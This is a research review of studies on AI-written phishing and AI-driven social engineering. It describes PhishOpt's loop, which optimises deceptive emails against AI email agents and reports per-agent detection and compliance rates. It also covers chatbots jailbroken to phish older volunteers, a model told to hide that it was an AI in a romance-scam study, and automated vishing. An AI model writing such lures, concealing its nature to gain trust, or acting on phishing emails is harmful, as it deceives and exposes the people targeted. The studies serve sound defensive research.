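PhishOpt's loop improves a set of written instructions for producing emails. One model proposes a single small edit, and another writes a trial batch from the edited instructions. A judge rejects the edit if the emails look unrealistic. If the edit passes, the writer produces a new batch of phishing and harmless emails, and the target agent chooses what to do with each. PhishOpt keeps the edit only if the agent does worse than it did under the best instructions so far. The test covers only deception, so it excludes emails that try to override the agent's instructions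 or imitate system commands. Unlike Sato's algorithm, PhishOpt improves a single set of instructions instead of a population.

The score combines three rates:

*J* = 0.5(1 − *D*) + 0.3*C* + 0.2(1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)

*D* is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. *C* is the share for which it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. *F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PD* / (*P* + *D*), where *P* is precision, the share of emails handled as phishing that were phishing. An agent that makes no mistakes scores 0, and one that misses every phishing email and complies with all of them scores 1.

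An agent that detects 10% of phishing emails, complies with 45% and never flags a harmless email would have an *F*<sub>1</sub> of 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The three terms are then 0.45, 0.135 and 0.164, so *J* is about 0.75. Detection failures account for most of the score, partly because *D* counts twice, directly and through *F*<sub>1</sub>. Tan and colleagues recalculated the results without the last term, and the optimised emails still scored much higher than unoptimised ones for the same four agents.

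In the main test, all six agents caught every phishing email from public collections and complied with none. These collections have been online for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Emails from the loop gave different results. The table shows how each agent responded to the emails optimised against it, and the last column gives its worst detection rate across all six sets of optimised emails, including those aimed at other agents.

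| Agent | Detected | Complied | Worst detection, any set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| Grok-4.20 | 17% | 25% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% | 17% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% | 0% |

Gemini's results show that an agent can still be vulnerable when a search finds no working attack. The loop aimed at Gemini found nothing that worked, but emails optimised against Qwen got past Gemini about a third of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the emails aimed at it but seldom followed their instructions, which is why Tan and colleagues measure detection and compliance separately.

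They then had a model write one general set of instructions from the results and tested it on nine other agents without further tuning. Four agents (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max) detected under 10% of the phishing emails and complied with over 45%. Several of these are small or older models. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least 90%.

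These percentages are based on 11 phishing emails. "Under 10%" means an agent caught at most one, and the 95% confidence interval for one in 11 reaches 41%. The difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, but the rates are imprecise. GPT-5 mini caught eight of 12 emails when the instructions came from the loop aimed at Claude Sonnet 5.

The good results also need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 11 phishing emails, but its precision of 55% implies that it treated all nine harmless emails the same way. GPT-5.6 did so with eight of the nine. Some of this may be ordinary tidying, because archiving a routine notice is sensible and counts as detection under these rules. But GPT-5.6 explicitly reported five harmless emails, which is a real problem for an owner who wants to receive their mail. Its *J* of 0.05 barely reflects this.

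Tan and colleagues scored the action each agent chose and the reply it drafted, but did not carry out the actions or send the replies. The agents all had the same instructions and saw one message at a time. A company's product might also check the sender or ask the owner before releasing a password, and either step could stop an attack that succeeds in this test.

### Using simulation to prepare defences

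Simulation is easiest to justify when its output trains or tests software. PEEK's emails improved detectors even though the evidence of their realism came from ChatGPT. Detectors trained further on these emails reached over 88% accuracy, and about 70% when other software altered the wording of emails to evade them. Training on two existing collections of AI-written phishing helped less. Emails that would fool nobody can still improve a detector, as long as they share features with the ones attackers send.

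SE-VSim exposed a similar gap in existing detectors. They had the most trouble recognising partly successful conversations, in which the attacker builds trust but has not yet asked for much. Kumarage and colleagues built a detector that considers the victim's personality and the attacker's tactics as well as any information exchanged. It reached 81.3% accuracy, against 68.0% for the best earlier system they tested. However, their detector was given each victim's personality in advance, which a real service would have to infer.

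The evidence provides less support for advice to people. A simulation can suggest that attackers will avoid the warning signs in a published list, which is useful to anyone writing such a list. It cannot yet show which wording would protect more employees, because the link between a model's rating and a person's behaviour is untested. Simulation is still an inexpensive way to choose which few ideas to test with volunteers, and it doesn't require deceiving anyone.

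The same loops could help attackers, and the researchers differ in what they release. Qi and colleagues said they would publish their code and emails. Tan and colleagues release the optimised instructions but withhold the emails, and they acknowledge that a determined user could use the instructions to produce similar ones.

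## Experiments with volunteers

Researchers have to test a phishing message on people to find out whether it would fool them, even if a simulated victim rates it highly. These tests need ethical approval and usually the participants' consent, and asking for consent affects the results. People who sign up for a study are not a random sample of email users, and what the researchers tell them may put them on guard or make them more likely to click. If participants are told everything, they are judging emails they know to be fake. If they are told little, they behave more normally, but the researchers are deceiving them and have to tell them the truth afterwards.

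### The gift-card experiment

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) first reported an experiment with 112 participants that is now mainly of historical interest but shows how much the method of counting can matter. The researchers recruited people around a university with flyers and emails, offered them a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Although the sign-up form asked about hobbies, favourite brands and newsletters, the researchers sent everyone an email on the same theme, a gift card for a coffee chain, to keep the groups comparable.

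The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 28. The control group received an existing phishing email about the same chain. GPT-4 wrote the second group's email. The researchers wrote the third group's email using the V-Triad, a set of guidelines developed manually from real phishing emails, and used the same guidelines to improve GPT-4's email for the fourth group. Anyone who did not click received the same email again three days later.

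Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the follow-up message and claimed their reward. The researchers therefore calculated each click rate both for all participants and for "active" participants, who had either clicked or answered the follow-up.

| Email | Click rate, everybody | Click rate, active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
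| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The combined method is far behind the human method in the first column but slightly ahead in the second. Dividing the first column by the second implies that nearly half of the combined group were inactive, compared with about one in eight of the V-Triad group. The second column is also biased upwards, because everyone who clicked counts as active, while someone who read the email but ignored both it and the follow-up is excluded.

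Each group received only one email text, so the experiment compared four particular emails more than the four methods of writing them. GPT-4's email did not name the university, and the researchers added a logo to both V-Triad emails. A more specific prompt and a logo might have narrowed the gap. A footer in every email disclosed that the email was part of a university study, but only one participant mentioned the footer afterwards.

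### The 54% result

For their next experiment, in 2024, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people in much the same way. Participants gave only their affiliation and field. In the two AI groups, the researchers' tool used GPT-4o to profile each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% covered the right person but had little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. This was a fairly easy test, because the tool started with each person's affiliation and field, and many academics have public web pages.

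For one of the AI groups, two researchers could correct the profile or the email before it went out. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only one or a few words, and the profile in 8% of cases. The two AI groups therefore received very similar emails.

The "human experts" were the researchers themselves. They wrote one email inviting students to join research projects and sent it to their whole group. The control email, a toned-down spam message, advertised a research workshop that charged a fee. All the emails had to pass the recipients' ordinary spam filters.

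The published percentages imply the following counts. The last column gives the range of true click rates that is reasonably compatible with each result.

| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated, with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

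The intervals are wide because the groups are small. For a rate *p* among *n* people, the usual approximate margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 25, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/25) ≈ 0.195, or about 20 percentage points either way.

The margin of error for a difference between two groups is wider than for a single rate, because both rates are uncertain. The rates for the automated and expert emails differed by less than one percentage point, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 points in the AI's favour. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed on par with the experts. The result is compatible with that conclusion, but also with a large advantage for either side. They chose the sample size to detect large differences, which takes far fewer people than showing that two methods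 are equal. If the two methods were equal, a study would need about 425 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 points.

A formatting mistake makes the result for the expert emails harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link covered all the remaining text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12, Fisher's exact test). But if the mistake did raise the click rate, correctly formatted expert emails would have done worse than the AI emails.

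The advantage over the control email is much clearer, at 42 points with a margin of error of about 23. Its cause is less clear, because the control email had a different author, made a different offer and asked for money. The expert email did as well as the AI emails without any research on individuals. In a group of only students and academics, an attractive research opportunity may have been enough. The researchers would have needed a control email with the same offer but no personal details to measure the effect of those details.

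Participants' explanations give some evidence that personalisation made the emails more convincing. About 40% of the survey responses in both AI groups named it as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. However, people do not always know why they clicked, and the researchers classified the answers together without checking whether they would agree when working independently.

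Recruitment may have both raised and lowered the click rates. Participants had agreed to receive emails that used the details they gave, so a stranger's message about their subject would have surprised them less than usual. But many may never have seen the emails. The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Since 44 people clicked, only 16 of the 57 who did not click showed any sign of checking their email. The click rate among people who read the emails was probably higher than the table shows, but there is no way to tell by how much.

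Heiding and colleagues also compare their two experiments to show that AI phishing improved between 2023 and 2024. Language models improved in that time, but the experiments are a poor measure of how much phishing improved. They used different pretexts, and the earlier one gave people a second chance to click. The researchers scored the emails themselves, and judged that 71% of the later AI emails needed no changes, up from 25%. The 2023 scores are all multiples of 25%, as they would be if only four emails were scored. The 54% click rate is also used to estimate attackers' profits, so its uncertainty affects that estimate too.

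### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a trial with 108 older volunteers that Reuters helped to organise. The trial had a lower click rate and no control group. The researchers recruited the volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and the volunteers agreed to take part in a study of behaviour around emails. Each received one to three emails written by chatbots after the researchers had got past the chatbots' safeguards.

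Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve people who clicked on a link as "compromised", although clicking only took them to a page explaining the study. Twelve is 11% of the participants but 4.5% of the 268 emails, because most participants received more than one.

The numbers for individual chatbots are too small to rank them. Meta's emails drew eight clicks from 91, and DeepSeek's drew none from 40. But none out of 40 is compatible with a true click rate of up to about 9%, the same as the rate for Meta's emails.

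The 11% and the 54% do not show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the experiments differed in other ways. The example that Heiding and Lermen publish is a short offer of free coffee with a space for the recipient's name, whereas the tool in the university experiment researched each person. Heiding and Lermen also think their participants were more cautious because they knew about the study and received several emails within a few days. Their trial had no group that received ordinary scam emails, so it cannot show whether the chatbots' emails worked better.

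### Emails that participants know are fake

Francia and colleagues avoided deception in their survey of 180 working adults. They recruited the participants in the US through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant gave their name, employer, job title and duties, a colleague's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Four emails failed to generate, so the participants rated 1,436 in total.

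| Information available to the model | Average convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also colleague and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, convincingness rose by 2.4 points per level (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.5), and the odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% (13% to 46%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the click rate itself rose by less than 28%. At the first level, 31.9% of responses were to open the link, so the odds were 0.319/0.681 = 0.47. A 28% increase brings the odds to 0.60, which is a click rate of about 37.5%. The percentages in the table rise more slowly, by an average of 3.7 percentage points per level, partly because the 28% is an estimate for an individual participant and the table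 averages over everyone.

Going from the first level to the fourth raised convincingness by fewer than eight points, which is small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 30. Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first in willingness to click. That level added the colleague and the project together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. GPT-4o also chose the scenario and the sender, which therefore varied between emails.

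Participants then explained what had and hadn't convinced them about the emails they rated highest and lowest. A third of their comments on personal details, 109 of 329, were negative. One email told a participant to fetch their lesson plans, and they objected, "I don't do lesson plans". Another mentioned an events team that the participant's workplace did not have.

An email about someone's job contains more details that the recipient can recognise as wrong than a generic email does, and one mistake can expose the pretext. Even accurate details did not help if the message broke with workplace habits. Some participants said that a shared document would normally reach them through Microsoft Teams, or that such a matter would be handled by phone. Of the 62 comments on the communication channel, 58 were negative. GPT-4o had information about the person's job but not about how their colleagues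 communicated.

The participants supplied the facts themselves, so many of these mistakes came from what the model added. An attacker who collects facts from the web would probably start with more errors and would often lack the facts that were most useful in this experiment, such as which colleague someone is working with on which project.

Telling participants that the emails were fake probably made them look harder for flaws, but choosing to open a link in a survey carries no risk, which could have made them less careful. The comparison between levels is more reliable than the overall share of participants who chose to open the link, because participants had the same information about the study at every level. The survey contained no harmless emails, so it cannot show whether personal details make phishing harder to tell from real messages.

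When participants did not choose the link, they chose to report the email less often at the fourth level than at the first (28% versus 37%) and to delete it more often (20% versus 14%). If employees did the same at work, their security team would receive fewer warnings about the most personal messages.

### A week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster gains the victim's trust by building a friendship or romance over weeks of text messages, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could do the trust-building part.

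The participants believed they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online and would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers told the model to hide that it was an AI, and they built software that gave it information from earlier conversations and made its timing and style look human. The human partners, recruited at the researchers' university, had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a plan that the researchers based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversations platonic.

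On the last day, the AI and the person each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the person.

This gap is less certain than it looks. Every participant had both partners, so the right test depends on how many people complied with only one of them, which Gressel and colleagues do not report. In the case most favourable to the AI, all four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI, and six others complied only with the AI. An exact test then gives *p* = 0.03. The *p*-value rises to 0.07 if only three of the four complied with both, and to 0.18 if none did. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some people may simply have preferred one app.

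The evidence on trust is stronger. In standard questionnaires about both partners, participants reported higher overall trust in the AI (*p* = 0.007). The separate scores for reliability and for trust in online contacts were also higher for the AI, but the differences were not significant at the usual 5% level. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener, and another called the conversation "almost addictive".

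Participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which made the AI's task easier than in a real scam. A stranger can stop replying, and Gressel and colleagues note that many targets of real scams drop out in the first days, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI would have kept their attention. Ten of the 32 people who started withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. The human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers get, so the comparison may favor the AI.

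The result depended on deception. Some participants wondered during the week whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all accepted its explanations. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one, compared with about half expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know the answer. But the conversations also contained enough clues for most people to identify the AI once they had a reason to look, so a warning at the start might have changed the outcome considerably.

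An experiment with chatbots that did not try to pass as human shows that being open about the AI does not remove every risk. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models with four sets of instructions. One set was ordinary, and the other three told the model to draw out personal information in different ways. The researchers had calculated that they needed up to 462 people to detect medium-sized differences, so this experiment is much better suited to comparing groups than the smaller ones.

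The malicious chatbots collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones. One type of malicious chatbot responded with sympathy and reassurance, and participants rated its threat to their privacy almost as low as that of the ordinary chatbot. An attacker could use this information to write a later phishing message, but the experiment only collected it.

### Automated phone calls

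Voice phishing, or vishing, used to need a person to make each call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a system that makes the calls itself (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). One program transcribes the other person's speech, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, and another program reads it out in a synthetic voice.

For ethical reasons, the researchers asked 240 people from Prolific to play the secretary of an invented company. Each received a list of public and confidential facts about the company and took three calls in random order. Two callers made harmless requests, and the other tried to get a confidential item, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. Participants did not know that the callers were software, but they had all told Prolific they were willing to take part in studies involving deception.

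The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds of 60 people and made the instructions stricter each time. Their breakdown of the failed calls gives the counts for the middle two rounds.

| Instructions to the secretary | Gave up the confidential item |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also: do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also: examples of what is confidential | 23 of 60 (38%) |
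| Also: callers have tricked the company before | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) gave up the information. This average depends on how many people were in each round, so the separate rates are more useful. They also show how strongly a study's instructions can affect its result, since the same system succeeded more than twice as often with the least-warned group as with the most-warned. The rounds took place one after another, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall in the success rate. The results of the last two rounds differ by only three people, which could be chance.

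Playing a role probably made people more willing to help, since the secretary's job was to assist callers and nobody lost anything by revealing an invented password. Figueiredo and colleagues accept that the rates do not carry over directly to real victims. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it shows that an automated caller can get information from people in this setting, but not whether it does better or worse than a person.

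Longer calls succeeded slightly less often, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that extra time gives people more chances to notice something wrong. But the system had instructions to end the call once it had what it wanted, so success could have made calls shorter. Of the 116 people who did not give up the information, 48 put the caller off without refusing, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email. That is also a sensible response to a real call, because it gives the company time to check who is asking.

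After learning that the callers were software, 68% of participants still described the calls as realistic. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) involved no deception. Participants knew in advance that they would hear both AI-generated and human voices, and they heard only the opening of each scam call. This tests whether people can hear a difference when they are listening for one. Someone who answers a real call has no such warning and also has to deal with the caller's request.

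## Field experiments in organisations

The people in these experiments had all volunteered, even if they didn't know what the experiment was really about. Many employers send simulated phishing to their staff as part of security training, without asking for volunteers, and researchers can add their own emails to such an exercise. Staff receive them at work among their real emails, and the results include people who would never join a study. The groups are also large enough to reveal differences that an experiment with 25 people per group would probably miss.

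An employer that hosts a field experiment controls part of its design. At the German university where Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment, the staff council insisted that clicks stay anonymous so that nobody could face consequences for clicking. The researchers therefore could not compare people by age or job. Participants also could not withdraw afterwards, because the researchers could not tell whose data was whose.

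### The experiment at TU Braunschweig

For each of TU Braunschweig's 7,741 employees, the researchers' software searched the web for the person's email address and read the first five results. One model extracted information about the person from each page, a second combined it into a profile, and a third chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders. A fine-tuned version of the third model then wrote the email. The senders belonged to organisations that might plausibly contact a university, such as research institutes and training programmes, so most of the emails were about topics such as conferences, seminars and possible collaborations. Some profiles mixed up people with similar names.

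The researchers found public information for 4,010 employees (52%). They picked 100 of these at random to receive hand-written spear phishing emails and sorted the other 3,910 into three groups of about equal size by the length of the profile the model had written. From each group they picked 200 people at random to receive generic emails, and the remaining 3,310 received automated spear phishing. The 3,731 employees without public information all received generic emails because the software had no information for personalising them.

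The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset message that a person had adapted from an earlier training exercise. The other was an invitation to a survey about internal communication, which the researchers chose from three drafts by GPT-4o.

A week before the first phishing email, all staff learned that an exercise was coming, but not when. They also received training material and instructions to delete suspicious emails without clicking the links. The phishing emails then went out over two weeks.

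| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, hand-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The table uses delivered emails throughout. The published rates do too, except the 10.0% for automated emails, which is a share of emails sent.

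### How much personalisation added

Czybik and colleagues presented the study at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. Their headline result is that personalisation makes people 2.74 times as likely to click. Including the hand-written emails in the spear phishing total gives this figure, with 354 clicks in 3,276 emails (10.8%), compared with 144 in 3,653 (3.9%) for the generic ones. The 2.74 is therefore not purely a result for automated phishing. The rates compared in the paper's introduction, 10.0% and 3.9%, give about 2.6. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, the announcement by the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives the advantage as 2.4, which is 10.0% divided by 4.1%. The announcement's introduction rounds the advantage up to three.

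A bigger problem is that the automated emails went only to employees with public information about them, whereas 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees without any. If the two groups differ in how readily they click, the ratio reflects that difference as well as the effect of personalisation.

People with and without public information seem to differ in how often they click. Among those who received the AI-written generic email, 6.8% of people with public information clicked, compared with 3.2% of those without, a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* ≈ 0.004). This may be partly because people without a web presence are more likely to have accounts they hardly use. Fewer of the emails sent to this group arrived.

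The researchers set aside 600 people from the three profile groups and sent them a generic email. These people allow a fairer comparison because public information about them was available. Their clicks are in the paper's appendix.

| Length of profile | Automated spear phishing | Generic, AI-written | Generic, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
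| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) |
| All with a profile | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| No public information | none sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Among people with a profile, the automated emails were clicked 1.5 times as often as the AI-written generic email (10.4% against 6.8%). The 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 to 2.4, so the advantage could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.06). The ratio is 2.1 against the human-written generic email (interval 1.2 to 3.5) and 1.8 against the two generic emails combined (interval 1.2 to 2.5), which drew 32 clicks in 547, or 5.9%.

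Personalisation therefore appears to have helped, but by less than the headline suggests, adding about 4.5 clicks per 100 delivered emails. Delivery was uneven despite random assignment, with the AI-written generic email reaching only 80% of its recipients and the human-written one 89%. Counting emails sent instead of delivered still changes little, giving ratios of 1.7 for the AI-written generic email and 2.1 for the human-written one.

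Even the ratio of 1.8 may not measure the effect of personalisation alone, because the emails also differed in topic. The personalised emails mostly concerned conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones concerned a password and a survey. Some staff may have found an invitation more interesting than a survey, regardless of any personal details in it. The control email in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues raises the same doubt.

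A master's thesis by Maroni (2026) found an effect in the same direction. It also built a system that starts with an email address, identifies its owner, collects public information and writes a message. In an experiment with technically aware participants, the personalised emails drew a substantially higher click rate than a traditional generic one. However, both studies share a weakness, because they compared many tailored emails with a single generic text.

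The hand-written emails did best, at 24.2% against 10.4% for the automated emails, a gap too large to be due to chance. One senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote all 100, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, and used the same sources and invented senders as the software. The 100 recipients were a random sample of the employees with public information, so the comparison with the automated emails is fair in that respect.

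The rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 34%, and it describes one author. Another expert might have done much better or worse. The result also differs from that of Heiding and colleagues, whose automated emails did as well as the experts' email. Those experts wrote a single text for their whole group, whereas this researcher wrote a new one for each person. The models at Braunschweig were also much weaker.

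### Why people with long profiles clicked least

At Braunschweig, people with short and medium profiles clicked about equally often, but those with the most information in their profiles clicked half as often. In this last group, 6.3% clicked on the automated emails and 5.5% on the two generic emails together. Almost all the benefit of personalisation came from the other two groups, in which 12.4% clicked on the automated emails and 6.0% on the generic ones.

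Czybik and colleagues blame the way the models handled the information. They argue that a model with only a few facts sticks to them and writes a short, focused email, whereas a model with many facts rephrases them and drifts off the subject. They support this with three measures of shared wording:

- The similarity between the text collected from the web and the profile, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 60th percentile it was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones.
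- The share of the words in the profile that reappeared in the email. The median was 0.18 for short and medium profiles and 0.17 for long ones.
- The overlap between the 15 most frequent words in the profile and in the email. It was 0.1 or less for 65% of the emails based on short profiles, 62% for medium and 70% for long.

Neither measure follows the click rate very closely. The first falls sharply between short and medium profiles, where the click rate barely changes, and falls less between medium and long ones, where the click rate halves. The second hardly changes, and it also counts against the explanation, because an email that repeats 17% of a long profile contains more words from the profile than one that repeats 18% of a short profile. Many of those words may be ordinary ones such as "university", but the figures don't show that emails to people with long profiles contained fewer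 personal details.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The researchers sorted people by the length of a model-written profile, which is only a rough guide to how much information about them is public. A profile could also be long because the model padded it or combined facts about several people with the same name, and emails based on such profiles would contain more mistakes. More detail did help in the survey by Francia and colleagues, but there the participants supplied the facts themselves.

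The employees with the longest profiles may also have differed from the others. They were probably often established researchers, who receive many unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore them. There is little sign that this group was more careful in general, since 5.5% of them clicked on the generic emails, compared with 6.0% of the other two groups. But those rates come from only 183 and 364 people, and a password reset email does not test whether someone recognises a dubious conference. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

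### Whether 10% is a lower bound

Czybik's team describe their click rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They used only local models, partly because the university's privacy rules required it and partly because an attacker who wanted secrecy might do the same. They used a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to read the web pages, and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 to write the profiles and emails. They chose these models partly for speed, since they had one graphics processor and thousands of people to process.

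These models were small when the researchers chose them, and open models have improved considerably since. Some available in late 2026 have around a trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest in the experiment. Those need far more hardware, but newer models of similar size to Phi-4 are also more capable and would run on the same processor. In a small trial with consenting participants, the researchers found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models, although they did not measure clicks. The hand-written emails also show that the information the software collected was enough for a much higher click rate.

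The researchers then treat the 24.2% for hand-written emails as an upper bound for better models, which is harder to justify. A more skilled writer, or one who spent more than seven minutes, could write more effective emails from the same pages, and a better model could also find more pages.

Another reason they give is that the staff knew an exercise was coming. They cite an earlier field experiment by Baillon and colleagues, in which people who had not been told this clicked more often. The university also trains its staff regularly, and the researchers expect less trained people to click more. The evidence for the effect of training is weaker. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They concluded from ten simulated campaigns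 that the usual kinds of training offer limited value. If that also holds at Braunschweig, the training did not lower the click rate by much.

Other features of the experiment probably raised the click rate. The emails bypassed the university's spam filter, and university staff often have public pages describing their work, which makes it easier to personalise emails to them than to the employees of most companies. Czybik's team accept that their click rates may not apply to other institutions. The 10% is probably a lower bound for the same staff with better models and no warning, provided the emails reach them, but it is not a lower bound for employees in general.

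BIFOLD goes further and suggests that the measured advantage over generic phishing is also a lower bound. Better models should make personalised emails more effective, but a warning presumably reduces clicks on generic emails as well. If it reduces both by the same proportion, the ratio between them doesn't change.

### Larger trials of unpersonalised emails

Three other large trials compared AI-written and human-written emails but sent the same text to everyone in a group. They tested whether a model can write as persuasively as a person, not whether writing a separate email for each person helps.

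In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked with the security team of a large public university in the United States to send simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email for each of three pretexts, from identical instructions. The emails bypassed the filters and appeared to come from inside the university, as if an attacker had already broken into an account.

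Overall, 12.2% of the people who received GPT-4's emails clicked (544 of 4,477), compared with 10.9% of those who received the professional's (508 of 4,652). The difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.3. Bethany's team mark it as statistically significant, but an ordinary two-sided test gives *p* ≈ 0.07. GPT-4 did clearly better for one pretext, at 10.3% compared with 6.7%, and the rates were nearly the same for the other two.

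This is much stronger evidence that AI matches a skilled writer than the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, where the margin of error for the same comparison was about 27 points. But to isolate the effect of the writing, Bethany's team adjusted the professional's drafts before sending them, so that they matched GPT-4's in sender, subject, degree of personalisation and urgency. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which of the two would have chosen the better approach if left alone. Each also wrote only one text per pretext, so GPT-4's success with one of the pretexts could have come from a single lucky phrase.

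Click rates in the trial depended heavily on the pretext. They ranged from 4.5% to 21.7% across the six emails, at one university and with the same instructions for both writers. Changing the pretext could raise the click rate almost fivefold, while changing the author raised it by 55% at most. This makes the different subjects of the Braunschweig emails a more serious concern, because that difference alone could account for the whole advantage of personalisation or have hidden a larger advantage.

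Bethany and colleagues also counted the people who entered data after clicking. There were 463, or 5.1% of all recipients. They made up 44% of those who clicked, both for emails written by GPT-4 and for those written by the professional. The researchers later sent all 463 a questionnaire, and 34 answered. Only one reported not checking the email for signs of fraud. Many had looked at the sender's address and found that it belonged to the university, but that check does not protect against a message from a colleague's account.

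Czybik and colleagues summarise the two larger trials in their literature review. The biggest, by Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), had 36,699 participants in organisations of different sizes. Click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. The trial also tested phishing with QR codes, so some participants may not have received an AI-written email.

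A click rate such as 30% is hard to interpret without its denominator, which is missing from the summary. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 21.5% of the people who received either of the two most successful emails clicked on the link, or 35% of those who opened the email. A click rate of 30% among people who opened an email could easily correspond to 15% or 20% among those who received it.

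The other trial, reported in a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski at Marquette University, had 23,743 participants. Sniegowski found that emails from fine-tuned models often appeared more credible than traditional phishing because they fitted the context and read better. This is consistent with the result from Bethany's team, but the summary gives no click rates, and an email can seem credible without persuading anyone to act on it.

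### Why click rates differ between organisations

The rates in these trials run from under 4% to over 30%, and AI explains little of that range. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analysed simulations that a training company ran for 36 organisations, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The company prepared the emails by hand and delivered 68,742 of them in 96 campaigns. Overall, 8.9% of recipients clicked, but the rates varied widely between organisations, and Braun's team conclude that results from one or two organisations do not generalise.

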